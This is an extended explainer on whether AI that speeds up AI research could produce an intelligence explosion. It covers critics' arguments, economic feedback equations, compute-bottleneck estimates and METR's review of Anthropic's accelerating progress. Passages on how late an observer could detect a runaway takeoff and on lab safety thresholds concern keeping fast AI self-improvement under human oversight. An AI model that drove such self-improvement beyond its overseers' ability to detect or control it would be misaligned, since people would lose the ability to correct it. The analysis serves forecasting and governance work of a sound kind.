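Thorstad also warns against trusting a curve because it has been steep so far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to human population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and growth has been slowing for decades. Thorstad thinks that claims of extraordinary growth require extraordinary evidence and that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't provided it, though he doesn't claim that the population example proves AI will slow down.

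Walsh's remaining objections are mostly about limits, such as the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve. Chalmers makes the good point that these limits would matter soon only if evolution had stopped very close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh accepts that machines can become more intelligent than humans.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued that a mind cannot become vastly more capable by redesigning itself, because intelligence works only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, a very gifted child who grew up without language or other people would not invent calculus. He argued that most of what lets people solve hard problems is stored outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a better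 brain alone would help much less than I. J. Good supposed.

Chollet added that civilisation already improves itself. Scientists build instruments and computers that help them do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet in his view science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, because each field gets harder and its researchers spend more time keeping up with one another's work.

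In 2012, Chalmers answered an earlier version of this objection from several critics, who said that AI would lack bodies and culture. He replied that developers can build these in, for example by giving an AI a robot body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. This is enough to show that superintelligence is possible, but not that it would come quickly. When Chalmers estimated how long it might take to simulate a human brain, he added a century for its body and surroundings.

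Since then, AI developers have found a much easier way to give a machine a culture, by training language models on a large part of what people have written. Chollet was therefore right that a great deal of intelligence is stored outside people's heads, but this made it easier for machines to acquire. His argument still has some force, because once a model has learned what people know, finding out something new may require experiments in the world, which take time.

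### What language models have shown

Hanson's prediction about leaks has held up well. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a year OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and none has kept a large lead for long. The best models are also very expensive to train, so a small team with few resources looks much less likely to overtake everyone than it did in 2008.

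Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about what intelligence is made of. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts and rules about the world by hand, because he thought broad knowledge mattered more than clever architecture, while Yudkowsky expected more from architecture. The systems that succeeded use one general learning method for translation, programming and mathematics, and hardly anyone enters rules by hand. Hanson can still argue that the knowledge was essential, since the method needed trillions of words that people had written.

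Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar argument in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view, because a simple design had quickly surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one board game was little evidence about general intelligence. Both can cite later language models as support, Yudkowsky because they are general and Hanson because they learned from human knowledge.

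Christiano predicted that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, and this has happened. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and METR estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate, while people still chose the research goals. This also makes part of Walsh's argument outdated, since he wrote in 2016 that every improvement to deep learning had come from human intelligence.

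Christiano's forecast of how soon AI would advance was less accurate than Yudkowsky's. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Both had thought this unlikely, so the result is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky. On this result alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view of AI progress about twice as much as Christiano's.

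Thorstad's claim about measurements needs some revision too. He wrote that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance, in tasks from chess to weather forecasting, and he challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure that grew exponentially. A year later METR published its time horizon, which grows exponentially. His chess example was already doubtful, because players' Elo ratings use a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in this ratio. Walsh had pointed out in 2016 that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

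Thorstad could answer that the money and computing power behind language models have also grown exponentially, so METR's graph doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. This objection is correct, and it applies to nearly all the evidence from language models. People have paid for most of the growth so far, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when AI does the work alone.

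Christiano's test hasn't produced a result yet, because world output is still growing at about 3% a year. Christiano would expect that rate early in a slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky would expect it just before a fast one.

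## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Economists can put diminishing returns and a growing supply of AI researchers into one equation and work out which would win.

### The feedback equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

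dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast A grows. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes a team of fixed size twice as long as the one before. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

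While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether growth speeds up or slows depends on how λ compares with β. Economists usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β. If r is below 1, growth slows as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth keeps speeding up, and A becomes infinite in a finite time.

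If r = 1.2 and β = 1, A's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If r = 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the three after the first six-month doubling take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. The table gives the total time in months.

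| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (one doubling) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 32 times (five doublings) | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| About 1,000 times (ten) | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| About 1,000,000 times (twenty) | 43 | 120 | 605 |
| Infinite | 46 | Never | Never |

The value of r alone doesn't determine the date. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the limit moves from 46 months to about 90. The 46-month example also uses a λ of 1.2, which is a rather optimistic assumption because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress.

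In this equation A measures efficiency, so the equation describes explosive growth in the number of AI researchers a company can run, even if they become no more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion. He thinks it is a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody knows how to include gains in intelligence in the equation, since there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

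### Why nothing becomes infinite

In the example with r = 1.2, the fifty-first doubling would take about four hours. No company could train and test a new AI system in that time, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If a company needs at least three months to build each new system, it can complete only fifteen rounds in 46 months. Each round might improve the software enormously, but fifteen finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The improvement can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. AI systems doing research run on the chips that they are improving, so they double the chips' speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months,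 and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Kurzweil didn't expect a mathematical infinity either. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred an equation in which growth is much faster than exponential but A always stays finite, because he couldn't see how anyone would get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". The Singularity he predicts for 2045 therefore differs from the singularity in these equations.

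Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, in their model, any fixed delay between making an improvement and putting it to work prevents infinite growth, however large r is. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.39, the number of doublings would itself eventually double about every six months, so software that had doubled ten times would have doubled twenty times half a year later.

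Ord thinks a less extreme course is quite plausible, in which each round improves the software by a fixed percentage. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then settle into a fast but steady exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually progress would level off near some ceiling, which might be well below the limits of intelligence, for example because training data leaves out a great deal that people know but never write down.

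A ceiling turns an exponential curve into an S-shaped, or logistic, one. In the simplest version, A's proportional growth rate is 1% lower than at the start when A reaches 1% of its ceiling, 10% lower at a tenth and 50% lower at half. Early data would therefore show very little sign of the ceiling.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modeled the history of AI as the sum of several S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm. They fitted this sum to the number of notable AI systems built since 1950 and checked the result against the number of AI papers published since 2008. They estimated that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. They concluded that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

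This is weak evidence against a feedback loop. A count of systems weights a minor model the same as GPT-4, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024. Jin and colleagues' formula has no term for AI doing research. It also leaves out new breakthroughs, which automated researchers would be looking for.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, though both rates are hard to measure.

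Epoch AI has its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much each change improves its playing strength. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by counting the tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

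The median estimates of returns to research are also above 1 for four other kinds of software, including image recognition. But Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for each and measured effort by counting authors of papers, so none of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to its estimate for Stockfish. The same method gives about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software research still seems to bring much better returns than research in general.

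Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, was more confident in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and found that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. In its model, that is enough for the first fully automated AI research to produce dramatically better systems within months, without new chips.

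The choice of what to count as research effort can move the estimate of r across the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, collected figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If staff are the only input, r is 1.3. If computing is the only input, r is 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give computing two-thirds of the weight, which makes r about 0.96.

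Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures also leave out research done elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", which pass information around a layer of the network and draw heavily on earlier work on image recognition. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

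Chan and colleagues' central estimate of r is about 1.39. Li and colleagues note that one estimate in that paper has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. They fitted a simple probability curve to this range and got a 74% chance that r is above 1, though they offered the curve as an illustration, not a forecast.

Even a precise estimate of r from past data might be a poor guide to full automation. Jones built his model for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an AI company might multiply its researchers by a thousand. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to finish.

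### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in an explosion driven by software alone the number of chips stays the same. Economists represent this with a production function, a formula for how much output several inputs produce together. Here the inputs are research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. How easily one can replace the other is their elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the inputs have equal weights, research output is:

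R = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. Ten times as many researchers raise R to 1.8, and a thousand times as many raise it to 1.998. Even an unlimited number can only double the research rate, because the 1/K term stays the same.

This ceiling depends enormously on the elasticity. The next table keeps the weights equal and the number of chips fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible research with unlimited researchers |
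|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the starting rate |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online analysis, considers a thirtyfold speedup, at which researchers would make a year's progress in twelve days. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same progress would take six months. To know whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion, economists would have to measure the elasticity much more precisely than anyone has.

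If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is exactly 1, a fixed supply of chips puts no ceiling on research output, but extra researchers help less when they get no extra chips. Ho and Whitfill show that an explosion on fixed chips then requires r multiplied by labour's share of research spending to exceed 1. They put that share at about a third, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. An r of 1.39, for example, becomes 0.46, and the original value would have to be above 3 for an explosion.

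Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and people from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on it, they can substitute it for people fairly easily. If the share falls, they need the two together.

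Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of this calculation. In the baseline version, which uses total computing power for research, labour and computing are substitutes, so a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. In the other version, which accounts for how large the best models have become, labour and computing are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, and a bottleneck is much more likely.

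The two versions give different results because the best models have grown along with the companies' supply of chips. If a company quadruples its computing power but a leading model also takes four times as much computation to train, the company can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Which version is right depends on whether researchers need full-sized experiments. If ideas that work in small models usually work in large ones, the baseline is the better guide.

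History gives some reason to doubt a hard limit. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were very low, the scarcer input should already have severely slowed research. This argument is less convincing if the important input is full-sized experiments, because their number has changed much less.

Ho and Whitfill want companies to settle the matter by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each achieves. That would be expensive for the largest experiments. A much cheaper start would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

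### Models of the takeoff

The threshold at r = 1 determines what happens in the long run, but it matters less in the first few months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates those months, starting when a company begins using AI that has automated AI research. The results depend partly on how much faster software improves initially and partly on whether the pace then rises or falls. Forethought keeps computing power constant and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power, so software would have to improve twice as fast as before just to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

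A large enough initial speedup can matter more than r. Suppose software efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, r is only 0.8, β is 1, and automation immediately makes research eight times faster. The first doubling then takes about three weeks. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but five doublings still take only five months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues would probably call that an intelligence explosion despite the slowdown.

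Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's studies, published one of the earliest formal models of AI takeoff in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a compute-centric framework and builds on a more general model that Davidson and other economists published in 2026. The newer model adds financial feedback loops, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for chips and data, which in turn produce better AI.

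The strengths of the loops add up, so loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can do so together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through money add 0.5, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. This seriously weakens any argument that considers only the compute bottleneck, because a company whose revenue is growing rapidly will buy more chips. However, the loops through money are slower, since chips and data centres take time to build.

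Ord lists 2025 work by Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project among the models that use continuous equations. In these equations, an improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas a real company has to train the next system first. Ord's point about generation time therefore applies to that work, most strongly to the last and steepest part of the curve.

A takeoff that starts with coding could also stall because AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed, however many AI engineers work on it. Progress would be fast until they used up that gain, then slow down unless AI had also learned to do the work limiting further progress, such as designing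 better kinds of network.

### Detecting an acceleration

The equations describe smooth progress, but real discoveries come at irregular intervals. In Li and colleagues' random version of the feedback loop, each new idea improves the software by a fixed percentage, and ideas arrive faster as the software gets better. They took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues and assumed that software efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. Under the smooth equation, efficiency then reaches infinity after about 17 months. When ideas arrive at random, the date varies, especially if progress depends on a few big ideas.

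They also calculated how soon an observer could tell an acceleration from steady growth. The observer's job is unrealistically easy, because the observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows in advance exactly what steady growth and the acceleration would look like, and makes a single decision with at most a 5% chance of error either way. All times in the table are in months.

| Each idea improves software by | Date of infinity (90% range) | Ideas needed to decide | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
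|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubles it) | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer decides with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but with less than two months left if each idea doubles the software's efficiency. A government that needs a year to prepare for an explosion of this kind, and wants a 95% chance of being ready, would have to begin while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at about 4.5 months, so the government would be too late even if it began preparing on the first day.

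These months illustrate the model, which has no ceiling, no delay and no shortage of chips. Nobody knows how large a typical idea is. Real observers would also be much worse off than the imaginary one, because they have to work out which papers and product launches contain a real advance. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers and had to withdraw three a day later because of a sign error.

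Li and colleagues also examined what happens if a company moves some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. To get exponential growth instead, the company would have to keep raising the share, reaching 47% when the software is ten times as capable as today's and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. That would prevent infinite growth in the model, but it wouldn't guarantee that safety research kept up.

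### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Because AI research isn't yet fully automated, Cunningham and colleagues study how strong the feedback loop of AI improving AI is while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone could keep progress speeding up, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They tentatively conclude that AI hasn't reached that point, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

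Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double effective research, which means research productivity must rise by about 15% per point. They estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

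At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises effective research by only about half. The feedback loop's strength is then roughly 0.6, where 1 is self-sustaining. By the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would still lead to about 2.5 improvements in total, counting itself.

The conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate that it grows tenfold when the whole process of developing a model is counted. If research inputs still triple each year, tenfold growth raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

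The 9% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, and it may well be too high. It comes from engineers' productivity, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast still waits just as long for an experiment to finish. In METR's survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff surveyed for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview said roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues find that such estimates are clearly rising, but that the size of the reported gains is hard to interpret.

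A loop could also pass the threshold without changing much outside AI companies if AI became very good at finding faster algorithms but not at messier work.

Better estimates would require a breakdown of research spending, which Chan and colleagues listed among the figures governments need. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on one part of that breakdown, the amount companies spend on computing power to run AI systems that do research.

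## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

Economists who model the feedback loop have to guess how much AI speeds up AI research, because the data they need to measure it belong to a few companies. METR staff examined some of those data inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

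### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much code each team produced, and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. Few outsiders, if any, have had this much access to an AI company's research.

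In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. The full version ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and estimates of how much progress came from computing power, data and algorithms. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which ones relied on removed evidence. Readers can examine the headline figure fairly well, but they mostly have to trust METR's explanation of it.

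Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

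METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, so it had a reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress. But METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company trying to impress investors with its speed would be unlikely to understate it.

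### How METR calculated the speed-up

The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the method with a hypothetical example in which the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, so the pace has doubled.

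METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Their overall judgement was that the pace had roughly doubled, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

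The estimate depends quite heavily on models that the public can't use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. Three of these models finished training between July and October.

The released models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress when Anthropic built Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. An index that normally gains 15 points a year would gain 28.5 in a year with a single jump of 13.5 points, which is also 1.9 times its usual gain. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continued the faster trend. They do make a single jump much less likely, but three models that no outsider can test are limited evidence.

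METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Suppose that in Thomas's example Anthropic would normally have gained 20 points a year but gained only 15 because of some early difficulty. A recent gain of 28.5 points would then be 1.9 times the earlier pace but only 1.4 times the normal pace.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Success on these tasks can make a system seem more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* summarizes an experiment from March in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Even if models are improving twice as fast at passing tests, they may be improving more slowly at writing code that people want to keep.

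The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR noted that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently risen again. Both points are from METR's own text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

### Whether AI caused it

A company that uses a lot of AI may progress faster for other reasons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) considered whether chance or a one-off increase in the computing power used for training could instead explain the rapid progress of early 2026. Outsiders could not easily rule out such an increase because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

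METR, which had Anthropic's figures, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Training computation was still growing, but no faster than before, which makes the acceleration more surprising. If software accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Forethought assumed for AI in general, and progress from computation continued at its old pace, software progress must have sped up 2.8 times for overall progress to speed up 1.9 times.

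METR's researchers estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. By that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times. To measure AI's share, Anthropic would have to do some of its research without AI for several months, which no company racing its competitors is likely to try.

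Hiring and a run of good ideas could each explain part of the rest. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay on an earlier METR result, Marcus credits much of the recent advance to conventional software that works alongside the language model, such as programs that run code and check answers. That explanation would fit METR's finding about training computation rather well. It would not show that AI played a small part, since AI may have written a lot of that software.

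METR thought that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. Staff told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant. METR found no highly significant contributions that AI working alone had made to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that such independent work would soon matter more. So the acceleration it measured came mostly from people working faster with AI, which is recursive self-improvement only in the weak sense.

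### What Anthropic and OpenAI had reported

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising all year. In May, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion, and that a survey of staff had too few respondents and badly framed questions. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. Six months later, METR itself found something close to this.

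In June Anthropic announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code into the company's software per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this increase meant for research productivity. He concluded that, if each line of code was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

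A simple version of the calculation shows how an eightfold increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in research output. If coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output and the usual economic formula applies, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code therefore doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If the AI-written lines are only half as useful as the old ones, useful code increases fourfold and output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

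In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and still found no sustained doubling.

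Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company could reasonably disagree, because the central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the part METR attributes to AI raises the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. But a safety threshold that depends on whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1 isn't much use when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

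In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures gives similar dates, passing 50% in February 2027 and 90% by December.

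The straight line is doubtful because a company hands over the easiest work first, so the last 20% may take far longer to hand over than the first. The share of work handed over is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. OpenAI had set this milestone for itself, and it is fairly modest. Help Net Security reported that month that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time. OpenAI's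 next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so there is no comparable outside estimate of how much OpenAI's progress has sped up.

### Experiments with developers and researchers

The company figures all compare the present with the past, when many other things were different too. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI.

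METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged their own speed. They thought the tools saved them 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked about 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

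Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the new recruits, AI cut the time a task took by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. But METR (2026) doubted this estimate. Developers who had come to rely on AI were reluctant to work without it, so the people and tasks that benefited most tended to be missing from the experiment. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and began redesigning the study.

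The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it in a trial, and the more the trial will underestimate its benefit. To get better evidence, researchers could pay participants a lot more or, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, randomly assign computing budgets inside a company, but either would be expensive.

Both trials were about software development, which is only part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from the internet. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar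 outcome.

Although two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since July, the result agrees with what METR heard at Anthropic. AI could do the engineering, which speeds up researchers enormously on some days, but it was bad at turning a question into a finding that experts would accept. People who supply the research judgement themselves can still get a lot of work out of the same system.

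### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had estimated about six times with Claude Mythos 5. Staff had estimated about four times with Mythos Preview, and heavy users of a still earlier model had given a median estimate of two times.

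Measured progress has at most tripled. The employees probably overestimate their own gains, and even a 12-fold gain for each person would probably produce a much smaller one for the company.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and with little effort. In a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan, one participant didn't believe the earlier median of two, because METR's trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. But if Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by the same factor of 1.5, a reported gain of 12 times would really be 8 times, which is still far above 1.9.

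Some of the remaining gap arises because people spend part of the time AI saves on less valuable work. Technical workers told METR (2026) that they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, but they typically said they worked three times as fast. A researcher who can make a chart in a minute will make charts that wouldn't have been worth an hour's work.

The company also needs computing power for its research. If labour has a one-third share in AI research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the cube-root formula applies again, and researchers who work 8 times as fast with the same computing power produce twice as much research. That doubles only the rate of software progress. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half comes from larger training runs, which staff can't speed up by working faster, total progress rises to 1.5 times the old rate.

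This is close to the 1.7 that METR's estimates imply for AI's contribution. The match is partly luck, since every number in the calculation is uncertain and Anthropic's researchers may well have had more computing power. Still, it shows that an employee's report of an eightfold gain can be true even when the company's progress has less than doubled.

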